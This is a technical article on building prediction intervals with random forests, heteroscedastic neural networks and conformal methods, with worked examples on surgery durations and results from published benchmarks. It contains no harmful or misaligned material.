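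As the dataset grows, each leaf must therefore contain more cases but a smaller share of the data. Leaves of about √n cases would meet both conditions, with 32 out of 1,000 cases (3.2%) and 316 out of 100,000 (0.3%). But the proof gives no rate of convergence, so the hospital cannot use it to choose a leaf size for 1,000 operations. The proof also assumes that the weights are independent of the outcomes. This assumption fails for ordinary trees, which use the outcomes to choose their splits. Wager and Athey solved this problem with honest trees.

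If the outcomes of m neighbours and the new case all have the same distribution, the range from the lowest to the highest neighbour's outcome covers the new outcome with probability (m − 1)/(m + 1). With 10 neighbours that is 82%, so even their full range is too narrow for a 90% interval. It takes 19 neighbours to reach 90% and 39 to reach 95%. A forest uses more neighbours than one leaf contains, because different trees group different cases together. But the more widely it has to search for neighbours, the less they resemble the new case.

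### Why the intervals are often too wide

Write f(xᵢ) for the true mean of a neighbour, σ²(xᵢ) for its noise variance, and f̄ for the weighted average of the neighbours' true means. With many neighbours, the weighted variance of their outcomes is approximately

Σᵢ wᵢ σ²(xᵢ) + Σᵢ wᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)².

The first sum is the average noise variance, which belongs in a prediction interval. The second is the variance of the true mean across the neighbourhood. If some neighbours are 50 years old and others 70, and older patients take longer to operate on, their times would vary even without noise. The new patient has only one age, so this variation doesn't apply to them.

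Suppose that the true mean varies uniformly over a range of 2 across the neighbourhood, which gives it a variance of 2²/12 = 0.333, and that the new case lies at the centre. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, its variance is 0.25 and the variance of the neighbourhood's outcomes is 0.583. If we treat the noise and these outcomes as normally distributed, a nominal 90% interval is √(0.583/0.25) = 1.53 times as wide as it should be and covers about 98.8% of outcomes for the new case. The same variation in the mean matters much less when the noise is large. With a noise standard deviation of 2, the variance of the neighbourhood's outcomes is 4.333, so the interval is only 4% too wide and covers about 91.3%.

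Coverage also depends on where the new case lies in its neighbourhood. With noise of 0.5, a case at the edge of this neighbourhood, whose true mean is 1 away from the centre, would have coverage of about 70%. In a single tree, all cases in a leaf share the same interval, and high coverage at the centre offsets low coverage at the edges. A forest averages over many trees whose leaves have different boundaries, so most new cases end up near the middle of their own neighbourhood. Coverage is therefore usually too high, except near the limits of the data, where all the neighbours lie to one side.

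*A Unified Framework for Random Forest Prediction Error Estimation* (Lu and Hardin, 2019) includes a simulation that matches the high-noise example. The mean varies uniformly over a range of 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and 49 of the 50 features are irrelevant. A 95% interval from the true distribution would be 7.84 wide. Even a forest that learned nothing and treated all training cases as neighbours would give intervals only 8.16 wide. The quantile regression forest's intervals had an average width of 8.04 and 94.9% coverage.

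The effect is large when the signal is strong. *RFpredInterval* used the standard test problem Friedman 1, in which five features determine the mean. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so an ideal 95% interval is 3.92 wide. With 5,000 training cases, the quantile regression forest's intervals had an average width of 10.8 and covered 99.5% of outcomes. Under a normal approximation, that width implies a variance of 7.6 among the neighbours' outcomes, of which the noise accounts for 1.

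In this problem, the quantile regression forest's coverage moved further from 95% with more data, rising from 97.8% with 200 training cases to 99.5% with 5,000, although the width of its intervals fell from 15.3 to 10.8. The forest's predictions improved faster than its neighbourhoods shrank. Over the same range, intervals built from the forest's out-of-bag errors narrowed by 37%, compared with 29% for the quantile regression forest, and covered about 95% throughout.

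A few badly chosen neighbours can distort an interval as much as many slightly different ones. In another of Lu and Hardin's simulations, the mean is 0 for a rare group of 5% of cases and 20 for everyone else, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The upper end of a 95% interval for the rare group should be 3.9, but the estimate rises to 20 if 5% of the weight falls on majority cases. Lu and Hardin found that the quantile regression forest misplaced the upper end for this group.

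*Random Forest Prediction Intervals* (Zhang, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) instead attributes wide intervals to the high variability of quantile regression forests, which estimate a separate distribution for each new case from relatively little local data. But such random error makes some intervals too wide and others too narrow, so unlike variation in the neighbours' means, it can't by itself explain coverage that is consistently above the nominal level.

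### Coverage on real data

*RFpredInterval* compared eleven kinds of forest intervals on eleven real datasets. Two datasets have two outcomes each, which makes 13 prediction tasks. The table shows coverage, with average width in brackets, for three methods at a nominal level of 95%.

The calibrated method also uses the outcomes of similar cases, but it adjusts the level of the interval until 94.5% to 95.5% of the training outcomes fall inside intervals built only from out-of-bag trees. The last column is for a method by Lu and Hardin that uses the similar cases' prediction errors instead of their outcomes.

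| Task | Cases | Quantile regression forest | Outcomes, calibrated | Errors of similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone age | 4,177 | 97.1% (8.03) | 95.3% (6.81) | 94.6% (8.05) |
| Absolute humidity | 6,941 | 99.2% (0.55) | 95.4% (0.33) | 96.6% (0.29) |
| Relative humidity | 6,941 | 98.9% (35.0) | 95.3% (22.5) | 97.1% (18.7) |
| Airfoil noise | 1,503 | 98.7% (20.4) | 95.2% (19.8) | 97.2% (12.9) |
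| Ames house prices | 2,929 | 98.7% (118) | 95.3% (80.5) | 96.1% (81.6) |
| Car fuel economy | 392 | 96.7% (12.0) | 95.3% (10.9) | 92.9% (9.76) |
| Boston house prices | 506 | 98.2% (15.7) | 95.3% (11.8) | 94.8% (11.2) |
| Computer performance | 209 | 96.5% (182) | 95.1% (163) | 93.9% (140) |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 98.2% (34.5) | 95.3% (27.2) | 95.7% (18.0) |
| Concrete slump | 103 | 95.6% (22.3) | 94.9% (20.6) | 94.7% (14.2) |
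| Cooling load of buildings | 768 | 98.5% (8.18) | 95.2% (7.90) | 97.7% (5.00) |
| Heating load of buildings | 768 | 98.8% (7.79) | 95.2% (7.17) | 98.7% (3.43) |
| Servo motor response | 167 | 98.3% (37.9) | 95.7% (32.9) | 96.6% (24.2) |

The quantile regression forest's intervals covered more than 95% of outcomes on every task and more than 98% on nine of them. The variance calculation predicts this pattern when the features explain much of the outcome. The true means are unknown for real data, so the table cannot show directly how much of the intervals' width comes from differences between those means.

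Calibration narrowed the intervals on all 13 tasks, sometimes by a third or more. In the package's worked example on Ames house prices, the calibrated procedure used a level of 88% to produce intervals meant to cover 95%. These intervals covered 95.8% of test cases.

But calibration changes the level of all the intervals together, and does not remove the differences between the neighbours' means. Intervals remain too wide where the mean changes quickly, and the lower level makes them too narrow where the mean is nearly flat. The effect on width seems to be large in the heating-load data, where the calibrated intervals had an average width of 7.17 and covered 95.2%, while intervals from the errors of similar cases covered 98.7% at less than half that width.

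Changing how trees split does not solve the problem either. Generalized random forests choose splits that separate the quantiles of the outcomes, not just their averages. In the same comparison, their intervals were wider than the quantile regression forest's on 12 of the 13 tasks. One likely reason is that the comparison used honest trees, which fill their leaves with only half of each tree's data and so need larger neighbourhoods.

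### Tuning the forest for its quantiles

Forest software usually has default settings suited to predicting averages: leaves of about five cases and a third of the features considered at each split. Berkowitz, Altman and Loughin (2025), in *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals*, instead choose settings by how well the forest estimates quantiles. For the 10% quantile, they calculate the share of training outcomes that fall below their out-of-bag estimates of that quantile, and select the settings that bring this share closest to 10%.

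For a prediction interval, they pair every combination of settings for the lower end with every combination for the upper end. They pick the pair that gives the narrowest intervals while still covering at least the nominal share of training outcomes. The two ends can therefore come from different forests, and using one forest for both gave substantially worse intervals.

They tested this on 1,080 simulated datasets from 108 settings, with 300 to 2,500 training cases and features that explained 25%, 50% or 75% of the variance. The noise was normal with a standard deviation of 1.2 in every dataset, so an ideal 80% interval would be 3.08 wide.

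| Method | Average coverage | Lowest and highest coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression forest, default settings | 80.3% | 69.8% to 90.4% | 3.65 |
| Quantile regression forest, tuned for quantiles | 79.8% | 70.8% to 88.6% | 3.58 |
| Out-of-bag errors of all training cases | 80.0% | 72.9% to 87.2% | 3.51 |

With default settings, average coverage was almost exactly right, unlike on the real data in *RFpredInterval*. But coverage was well above the target on some datasets and well below it on others, as one would expect if some forests have too few neighbours and others have neighbours that are too different. Tuning reduced the standard deviation of coverage across datasets from 3.5 to 2.0 percentage points, but made the intervals only 2% narrower on average, leaving them 16% wider than the ideal. The out-of-bag intervals did slightly better than the tuned ones,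 but the simulations favoured them because the ideal intervals, like the out-of-bag ones, had the same width for every case.

Tuning the forest to minimize squared error, the usual practice, made the quantiles worse than not tuning at all. Berkowitz and colleagues found that the coverage of the estimated 10% quantile was statistically indistinguishable from 10% in 95 of the 108 settings with quantile tuning, 37 with default hyperparameters and 30 with tuning for squared error. When they tuned for squared error, the estimated quantile was generally too high, which would make intervals too short at the lower end.

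Tuning cannot help when no available parameter values produce similar enough neighbours. In three of the settings, ten continuous features contributed equally to a strong signal. Even the best forest on the grid, chosen using the true distribution, had clearly biased quantiles in these settings. Making the cases in a leaf similar on all ten features would require far more splits than the data allow. Increasing the training set from 2,500 to 50,000 cases reduced the error in coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points.

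### Using the errors of similar cases

A more direct remedy, used by Lu and Hardin, is to subtract each neighbour's own predicted mean before measuring the spread, which replaces the neighbours' outcomes with their out-of-bag errors. If one past patient was expected to take 100 minutes and took 110, and another was expected to take 160 and took 170, their times differ by an hour but both errors are 10 minutes. In the example with noise of 0.5, perfect predictions would leave errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, however different the neighbours' means. Real predictions are imperfect, so the errors also include some of the fit's variance and bias, which a prediction interval should include anyway.

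Suppose the forest's out-of-bag predictions for operations A to E were 100, 110, 120, 135 and 160 minutes. The errors are then −10, −5, 0, 5 and 20 minutes. With the same weights as before, the 5% and 95% points of the errors are −10 and 20. Adding them to the prediction of 123 gives a 90% interval from 113 to 143 minutes, compared with 90 to 180 from the outcomes themselves.

Lu and Hardin weight each training case by how often it shares a leaf with the new case in trees grown without that training case. Their error-based intervals were narrower than the calibrated outcome intervals on 11 of the 13 real tasks, and also had higher coverage on seven of those 11. The clearest exception was abalone age, where their intervals had a width of 8.05, against 6.81 for the calibrated ones. Abalone age is measured as a whole number of shell rings, which may favor intervals that end exactly on whole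 numbers. Coverage of the error-based intervals was less dependable than that of the calibrated ones, ranging from 92.9% to 98.7%.

*RFpredInterval*'s own method also grows a second forest to predict the errors of the first. It adds the predicted error to the prediction and builds the interval from the errors that remain among similar cases. This reduces bias, and on the heating-load data it reduced the interval width from 3.43 to 1.48, with coverage of 95.1%.

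Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson (2025), in *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*, select the k training cases with the highest proximity to the new case. A training case's proximity is essentially its weight in the forest's prediction for the new case. To form the interval, they add quantiles of these neighbours' out-of-bag errors to the prediction. With small k, the interval reflects only local errors. When k equals the number of training cases, every new case gets the same width, as with ordinary out-of-bag intervals. On 35 datasets averaging about 8,200 cases, around 200 neighbours were generally enough for correct coverage.

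To compare methods, Rhodes and colleagues averaged a score over all 35 datasets and five nominal levels from 70% to 99%. The score is

1 / [width × (1 + |actual coverage − nominal level|)],

and higher is better. Their method scored 1.97, intervals from the out-of-bag errors of all cases 1.85, and quantile regression forests 1.76.

The ranking fits the variance argument but is weak evidence for it, because the score penalizes low coverage too lightly. A shortfall of 10 percentage points lowers the score no more than making the intervals 10% wider does. If errors are normal, shortening correct 90% intervals by 22% lowers their coverage to 80% but raises the score by 17%, which is more than the 12% by which the proximity method beat quantile regression forests. The interval score is proper, so this change would not improve it on average.

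## Intervals from networks trained to predict the spread

A quantile regression forest estimates the noise around a new case from similar past cases. A neural network does not store its training cases, but it can learn both the mean and the size of the noise as functions of the features. If operation times become more variable with age, the network can learn this from patients of all ages, so it does not need many past patients of exactly the new patient's age. Bishop and Qazaz motivated this approach in 1996 by noting that most regression methods assumed constant noise variance, although in many applications it is more realistic to let the variance depend on the inputs.

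### Mean-variance networks

The network that Nix and Weigend (1994), in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, proposed has two outputs, the expected outcome m and the noise variance v. A function such as softplus, log(1 + eᵘ), keeps the variance positive. Training minimizes the average of the Gaussian loss over the training cases:

½ log v + (y − m)²/(2v).

Apart from a constant, this loss is the negative logarithm of the density that a normal distribution with mean m and variance v has at the outcome y. A larger v reduces the loss from a given error but raises the first term. If the squared errors for patients with certain features average 400, the average loss is 4.30 for a predicted variance of 100, 3.50 for 400 and 3.81 for 1,600. The minimum is at 400, so the network learns to predict the average squared error as v. The 90% interval is m ± 1.645√v, or 87 to 153 minutes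 when m is 120 and v is 400.

An interval based on a normal distribution is always symmetric. If complications occasionally double the length of an operation, the interval's lower end will be too low, and the normal distribution will misrepresent the long upper tail.

### Quantile networks and the pinball loss

A quantile network makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. It predicts the ends of the interval as quantiles, using a loss that charges differently for outcomes above and below the prediction. For the quantile at level τ, the pinball loss of a prediction q is

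τ × (y − q) if the outcome y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below.

To find the 75% quantile of the durations of five operations that took 90, 105, 120, 140 and 180 minutes, we can choose the value q that minimizes a loss. Each minute by which an operation runs longer than q adds 0.75 to the loss, and each minute by which it runs shorter adds 0.25.

| Prediction q | Cost of outcomes above | Cost of outcomes below | Total |
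|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60.00 | 11.25 | 71.25 |
| 130 | 45.00 | 18.75 | 63.75 |
| 140 | 30.00 | 26.25 | 56.25 |
| 150 | 22.50 | 36.25 | 58.75 |
| 180 | 0.00 | 66.25 | 66.25 |

The total is lowest at q = 140. Between 120 and 140, raising q by a minute subtracts 2 × 0.75 from the total for the two longer operations and adds 3 × 0.25 for the three shorter ones. Beyond 140, it subtracts only 0.75 and adds 4 × 0.25. With many outcomes, the amounts subtracted and added are equal when a share τ of the outcomes lies below q, which is the definition of the τ quantile.

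A 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. The sum of the pinball losses for these quantiles, multiplied by 20, is the interval score at that level. A quantile network therefore trains on the same measure that Statnett used to compare its intervals.

If a separate network predicts each quantile, a patient's predicted 30% quantile can be higher than the 70% quantile, because nothing keeps the quantiles in order. This is called quantile crossing, and it does not happen with quantile regression forests. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) points out that crossed quantiles imply negative probabilities. If the two ends of an interval cross, no outcome can fall inside it.

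Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction*, build the order of the quantiles into the network. One output gives the lowest quantile and the others give the steps from each quantile to the next. A softplus function makes every step positive, turning a raw value of −3 into 0.05 and leaving a value of 30 almost unchanged. On six patient survival datasets, coverage was closer to the nominal level than with competing methods. But the networks were also more elaborate than those in earlier quantile methods, so the improvement may not come from the ordering. Ordered quantiles can still be too close together, which makes the interval too narrow.

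Other networks output the two ends of the interval and are trained directly on width and coverage. A typical "quality-driven" loss adds the average width of the intervals that contain their outcomes to a penalty that applies when coverage in a batch of training cases falls below the target. Morales and Sheppard (2025) point out in *Dual Accuracy-Quality-Driven Neural Network for Prediction Interval Generation* that training can get stuck if every interval misses its outcome, because the width term is then zero, its lowest possible value. Early in training, for example, an interval might run from 0.1 to 0.2 when the outcome is 24. They replace the width term with the distances from the outcome to both ends, which add up to 47.7 in this example.

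A network can also lower a quality-driven loss by covering too few of the high-noise cases, which makes its intervals narrower on average, as described earlier. It cannot lower the pinball loss this way, because the true quantiles minimize that loss for each kind of case separately.

### Why the learned spread is often too small

Mean-variance and quantile networks learn the spread from their errors on the training cases. If a network has fitted some of the noise in those cases, these errors are smaller than its errors on new cases.

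The size of the effect can be calculated exactly for linear regression. With n training cases, p fitted coefficients and noise variance σ², the average squared error is σ²(1 − p/n) on the training cases and σ²(1 + p/n) on new outcomes for cases with the same features. The table applies these formulas to 1,000 operations with a noise variance of 400. Its nominal 90% intervals use the variance estimated from the training errors.

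| Fitted coefficients | Interval from training errors | Interval needed for new cases | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±32.1 minutes | ±33.7 minutes | 88% |
| 300 | ±27.5 minutes | ±37.5 minutes | 77% |
| 900 | ±10.4 minutes | ±45.3 minutes | 29% |

A network usually has far more weights than training cases, but early stopping and weight decay limit how closely it fits the training data, so the size of its training errors depends on how it was tuned. In the extreme case, it fits every training outcome exactly. The Gaussian loss then has no minimum, because ½ log v keeps falling as the predicted variance v approaches zero. A quantile network reaches a pinball loss of zero by placing every quantile on the training outcome, which leaves intervals of zero width.

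Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, saw this collapse when they trained mean-variance networks on 110,000 molecules. For one property, the energy of the highest occupied electron orbital, the average Gaussian loss on test molecules was 281, which means the typical error was more than twenty times the predicted standard deviation. After they multiplied all predicted variances by a single constant, chosen on held-out molecules, the loss fell to −1.94. The network had often ranked the molecules correctly by uncertainty, but its predicted variances were on the wrong scale. The collapse was much milder on two tabular datasets, where the same correction lowered the loss only from 0.68 to 0.55 for Californian house prices and from 3.43 to 3.38 for the release years of songs.

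Networks thus tend to give intervals that are too narrow, whereas quantile regression forests often give intervals that are too wide because the neighbouring training cases they use differ in their true means. These tendencies alone can make the intervals differ in width, even when both methods predict equally well and the noise is the same for every case.

### How the Gaussian loss neglects badly fitted cases

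A mean-variance network can also fail in its predictions of the mean. Differentiating the Gaussian loss for one case gives

gradient for the mean: (m − y)/v

gradient for the variance: 1/(2v) − (y − m)²/(2v²) = (v − (y − m)²)/(2v²).

The gradient for the predicted variance v is zero when v equals the squared error, so gradient descent moves v toward that value. The gradient for the predicted mean is the error divided by v. If two patients' operations both last 30 minutes longer than predicted, and the network predicts a standard deviation of 10 minutes for the first and 60 for the second, the gradients for the mean have sizes 30/100 = 0.3 and 30/3,600 = 0.008, so the same error has 36 times as much influence on the predicted mean for the first patient.

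Once the predicted variance for each case matches its squared error, the gradient has size 1/|y − m|. A case with an error of 3 minutes then has ten times the influence of a case with an error of 30 minutes, whereas under squared-error loss it would have a tenth of the influence.

This weighting is right if the large errors are noise, since a noisy outcome gives less information about the mean. Nix and Weigend presented it as an advantage that improved predictions on new data. But large errors can also mean that the network has not yet learned the pattern, and the loss cannot distinguish the two. In one of Nix and Weigend's tests, on low-noise measurements of a laser, the predicted error bars mainly showed where the model was wrong. When the network raises the variance for badly fitted cases, those cases have less influence on the mean, so the fit there improves more slowly and the variance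 stays high.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, using a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error found the best fit within 100,000 updates, but one trained on the Gaussian loss still missed part of the curve after 10 million. The second network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance large enough to cover the waves, and then began to fit the curve from the left. A flat line through this curve leaves an average squared error of 0.08, while the noise variance is 0.0001. Each case in the part already fitted therefore had up to about 800 times the weight of a case in the rest.

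Their repair, β-NLL, multiplies each case's loss by vᵝ, with β between 0 and 1. The calculation of the gradients treats this factor as a constant, because the network could otherwise lower its loss by changing the weights. The mean gradient becomes

(m − y)/v^(1−β).

With β = 0 this is the original loss, and with β = 1 the network learns the mean as it would with squared error. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5, which would reduce the 36-fold difference between the two patients to sixfold.

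On the sine curve, β = 0.5 solved the problem. In a simulated task of predicting how a pushed object slides, it reduced the typical error from 0.0192 to 0.0064, about as low as with squared error. With the original loss, the network had fitted easy cases very accurately and assigned high variance to a group of hard ones, which were the most important because they involved physical interactions between objects.

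On 12 standard regression datasets, the gain was smaller. Networks trained on squared error alone were the most accurate, or statistically tied with the most accurate, on all 12. The original loss achieved this on five, and β-NLL with β = 0.5 on seven. On the yacht data, β = 0.5 raised the typical error from 1.22 to 2.35. β-NLL therefore recovered only part of the accuracy lost by learning the variance together with the mean.

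### Regularizing the mean and the variance separately

The shrunken variances and the neglected cases occur at opposite ends of a range of penalties. In *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) used separate networks for the mean and the variance, each with its own weight-decay penalty. When the mean network had almost no penalty, it fit the training outcomes exactly and the predicted standard deviations shrank to zero. When it had most of the penalty, its predictions became flat and the variance network treated all remaining variation as noise. Useful fits lay between these extremes, but small changes in the penalties could cause a sudden jump from one failure to the other.

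Wong-Toi and colleagues tested whether particular networks caused the failures by replacing both networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalizing how steeply the functions changed. They used methods from statistical physics and numerically found the functions that minimized the loss. These functions failed in the same ways, so the problem comes from combining very flexible functions with the Gaussian loss.

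Choosing two penalties normally requires a two-dimensional search. Wong-Toi and colleagues found that a one-dimensional search is enough if the total penalty falls while more of it shifts from the mean to the variance. In their theory, this path always crosses the region of useful fits. With 20 settings per penalty, this search takes 20 training runs instead of 400.

The resulting models had a lower squared error for the mean than β-NLL on five of six datasets. But some of the differences are too large to be informative. On standardized house prices, where always predicting the average gives a squared error of about 1, β-NLL averaged 850 and the new method 1.22. β-NLL training had evidently diverged in some runs, and the new method had learned little about the mean. On data from a power plant, where both trained properly, the squared errors were 0.03 for β-NLL and 0.04 for the new method.

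Jordahn and colleagues raise a more general objection to penalizing the mean. Very large networks often predict new cases better after they have fitted the training data perfectly. A penalty strong enough to keep training errors realistic might therefore make predictions worse.

### Fitting the variance afterwards

If errors on the training data are misleading, the variance can instead be learned from other data. Jordahn and colleagues do this in four steps:

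1. Train a network for the mean only, using squared error, and then freeze it.
2. Run held-out cases through the network, recording its errors and the values in each of its layers.
3. For each layer, fit a weighted sum of these values, passed through softplus, that predicts the variance. This step minimizes the Gaussian loss on the held-out cases while the mean stays fixed.
4. Average the normal distributions from all layers. They share the same mean but have different variances.

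Learning the variance cannot reduce the mean network's accuracy, because that network never changes. The idea comes from Nix and Weigend. In one phase of training, they also fitted the variance to held-out cases with the mean frozen, but their network was shallow and they then trained the mean and variance together.

The earlier layers matter because training for the mean can discard information about the noise. For example, two types of operation may both take 120 minutes on average, but one always takes close to that and the other ranges from one to three hours. A network trained only to predict the mean may give both types the same values in its last layer, and no function of that layer could then predict different variances for them. Jordahn and colleagues found that intermediate layers generally worked better than the last one, and that averaging over all layers usually worked best.

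Tests of the method covered 13 tasks: predicting ten molecular properties, people's ages from photographs, house prices and the release years of songs. The method had the lowest Gaussian loss on ten of the 13 tasks, even though all the mean-variance networks in the comparison also had their variances rescaled on the held-out data. In one experiment, it needed only 200 held-out molecules to outperform these networks. The method also works on models that would take too much computation to retrain. For a chemistry model trained on 100 million molecules, it lowered the loss to −1.36, from 0.29 with a single variance for all molecules.

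The next table shows results for nominal 90% intervals, averaged over the 13 tasks. Widths are relative to those of split conformal prediction, which here gives every case in a task the same width. The last column shows each method's average rank by interval score among nine methods, where 1 is best.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance network, Gaussian loss, rescaled | 93.7% | 1.58 | 6.1 |
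| Mean-variance network, β-NLL, rescaled | 93.3% | 1.29 | 2.9 |
| Variance fitted afterwards, average over layers | 94.3% | 1.40 | 4.0 |
| Variance fitted afterwards, one sum over all layers | 89.4% | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| Split conformal prediction | 89.9% | 1.00 | 5.1 |

The rescaled networks' intervals cover too many observations at this level, probably because rescaling matches the average squared error, which a few very large errors inflate. At a nominal level of 99%, they cover only 98%. A normal distribution cannot fit both the middle and the tails of such errors.

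The last two rows have almost the same coverage and average width, but the intervals with learned variances have a much better interval score because they are wide where the errors are large. When Jordahn and colleagues adjusted the levels so that coverage was exactly 90%, learning the variance with the single sum made the average interval 2% wider than the constant one, but the median interval 15% narrower. Most intervals were narrower, and a minority were much wider.

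Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see the gradient problem. Their networks trained on the ordinary Gaussian loss predicted the mean about as well as those trained on squared error. They suspect that earlier studies stopped training when the Gaussian loss on validation data stopped improving. That loss starts to rise once the variances become too small, possibly long before the mean has finished improving. Jordahn and colleagues instead chose when to stop based on the error of the mean. Stopping too early could explain some of the earlier failures, but not the one on the sine curve, where 10 million updates were not enough.

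### A comparison on critical heat flux

The critical heat flux is the most heat that water in a heated tube can carry away before boiling stops it from cooling the wall effectively. Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, predicted it from 22,872 measurements relevant to nuclear reactors. They compared several kinds of network intervals, each with a target coverage of 95%. Half-widths are given as a percentage of the predicted flux, averaged over all the data.

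| Method | Typical error of the mean | Half-width | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | 10.1% | 31.4% | 93.1% |
| Conformal, scaled by a predicted error size | 10.1% | 22.8% | 96.9% |
| Mean-variance network | 10.8% | 20.8% | 97.2% |
| Mean-variance network, only the output layer retrained | 10.3% | 39.6% | 99.2% |
| Quality-driven network | 10.1% | 24.0% | 96.0% |
| Bayesian mean-variance network | 11.1% | 17.5% | 95.6% |

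The Bayesian network, which treats its weights as random and samples them repeatedly, has the narrowest intervals and still reaches the target, but its predictions are the least accurate. The constant intervals do badly partly because they are measured in percentages. They extend 302 kilowatts per square metre to either side of every prediction, which is a large percentage when the predicted flux is small.

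None of the mean-variance networks has the low coverage expected from shrunken training errors. But Cazzola and colleagues discarded models that missed the target coverage, and they changed the loss. For the non-Bayesian networks, they weighted the logarithm by 0.4 and the squared error by 0.6. The predicted variance that minimizes this loss is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times the average squared error, which makes the intervals 22% wider than the ordinary Gaussian loss would. The coverage in the table is therefore weak evidence of whether the ordinary loss gives correct intervals.

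The shrinkage is still visible when the test cases are compared with the rest. The mean-variance network's intervals missed 2.8% of the test cases but only 0.9% of the full dataset. Since the test set was a tenth of the data, the intervals must have missed about 0.7% of the remaining cases, a quarter of the test rate.

Of the three non-Bayesian mean-variance networks that Cazzola and colleagues tried, the one in which they retrained only the output layer gave the most accurate predictions but by far the widest intervals. The half-widths of these intervals, as percentages of the predicted flux, varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points compared with 12.2 for the network trained from scratch. This fits Jordahn and colleagues' finding that the last layer of a network trained for the mean can lack the information needed to predict the variance.

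Cazzola and colleagues argue that learning the mean and the uncertainty together lets a network represent the physics better. They note that the network's intervals widen where the vapour proportion is between about 0.25 and 0.5, in the transition between two mechanisms of cooling failure. The scaled conformal intervals also widened in this range, although they came from a frozen network and a second, smaller network trained to predict the size of the first one's errors. Joint training was therefore not necessary to detect the transition.

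## Intervals from errors on held-out data

The third approach sets the width of the interval from the model's errors on held-out data, which are cases not used to fit the model. It does not rely on the model's own estimate of its error, because that estimate is often too small for networks and too large for quantile regression forests. This also avoids estimating noise, variance and bias separately.

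### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns this idea into a procedure with a guarantee. Its simplest version, split conformal prediction, produces 90% intervals in five steps:

1. Divide the data at random into a training set and a calibration set of m cases.
2. Fit any model to the training set.
3. Compute the absolute error |y − f̂(x)| for each calibration case and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
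4. Let q be the k-th smallest error, where k is 0.9 × (m + 1), rounded up.
5. For a new case, give the interval f̂(x) ± q.

With 99 calibration operations, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 34 minutes and the model predicts 120 minutes for a new patient, the interval runs from 86 to 154 minutes.

The proof that this works uses only the rank of the new operation's error when it is sorted with the 99 calibration errors. None of these 100 operations was used to train the model, so if they come in random order and no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval covers the new outcome exactly when the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, that is, when its rank is 90 or lower. The probability of this is 90/100. In general the probability is k/(m + 1), which is at least 90% and exceeds it by at most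 1/(m + 1). With 50 calibration cases, for example, k is 46 and coverage is 46/51, or 90.2%. With fewer than nine, k is larger than m, and only an infinitely wide interval would guarantee at least 90% coverage.

The proof does not depend on the model or on the shape of the noise. Suppose expected operation times have a standard deviation of 40 minutes across patients, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20 minutes. A model that predicts the overall average for everyone still gets 90% coverage. But assuming normal distributions, its intervals are about ±74 minutes, while those of a model that predicts each patient's expected time exactly are about ±33 minutes.

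The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. A hospital that calibrates once, with 99 operations, may have drawn unusually small errors. The standard deviation of actual coverage across calibration sets is 3 percentage points with 99 operations and about 1 point with 999.

### What exchangeability requires

The rank argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. *Conformal prediction* (2024) describes this as a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution. Patients picked at random from a finite list, without replacement, are exchangeable but not independent, because each pick changes who is left.

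Exchangeability fails when the new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases. Suppose the hospital calibrates on last year's operations, and then a change of staff makes all errors 20% larger. If the errors are normal, coverage falls from 90% to 83%. Coverage would also fall if the calibration operations came mostly from patients whose earlier operations were in the training set, while the new patients had no operations in it.

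The calibration cases must not influence the fit. In the bootstrap method of *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals*, each network trains on a bootstrap sample, and training stops when the error on the 37% of cases outside the sample starts to rise. Because the stopping point is chosen to suit those cases, their errors will tend to be slightly smaller than errors on new cases.

### Out-of-bag intervals for forests

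Split conformal prediction sets aside calibration cases that the model can't train on. A random forest can train on all the cases, because it has an out-of-bag error for each one. Zhang and colleagues use a single forest for both the prediction and the interval. They take the forest's prediction for a new case and add and subtract the 90th percentile of the absolute out-of-bag errors. If the errors are clearly skewed, they use the 5th and 95th percentiles of the signed errors instead.

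The rank argument no longer holds exactly for out-of-bag errors, because the prediction for a new case averages all the trees, while an out-of-bag prediction averages only about 37% of them, a different selection for each training case. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove only that coverage approaches the nominal level as the training set grows. They assume that the forest's predictions converge to the true means and that the noise has the same distribution for every case.

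Simulations tested the intervals on limited data in 90 scenarios, which combined three mean functions, three kinds of noise, correlated or uncorrelated features, and five training sizes from 200 to 5,000. Only two of the ten features affected the mean. Each scenario used 200 datasets, with forests of 2,000 trees and 500 test cases per dataset to check the 90% intervals. Coverage was very close to 90% for both out-of-bag and split conformal intervals, even when the noise was heavy-tailed or its spread varied between cases. The out-of-bag intervals tended to be the narrowest. Quantile regression forests gave narrower intervals only where their coverage was well below 90%.

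The same pattern appeared on 60 real datasets of 96 to 45,730 cases. Out-of-bag intervals were narrower than split conformal intervals on almost all of them, as one would expect, since the out-of-bag forest is trained on all the training data and the split conformal forest on only half. In a dataset on concrete strength, the coverage of both methods stayed stable when the leaf size and the number of features per split changed, while the coverage of the quantile regression forest moved above and below 90%.

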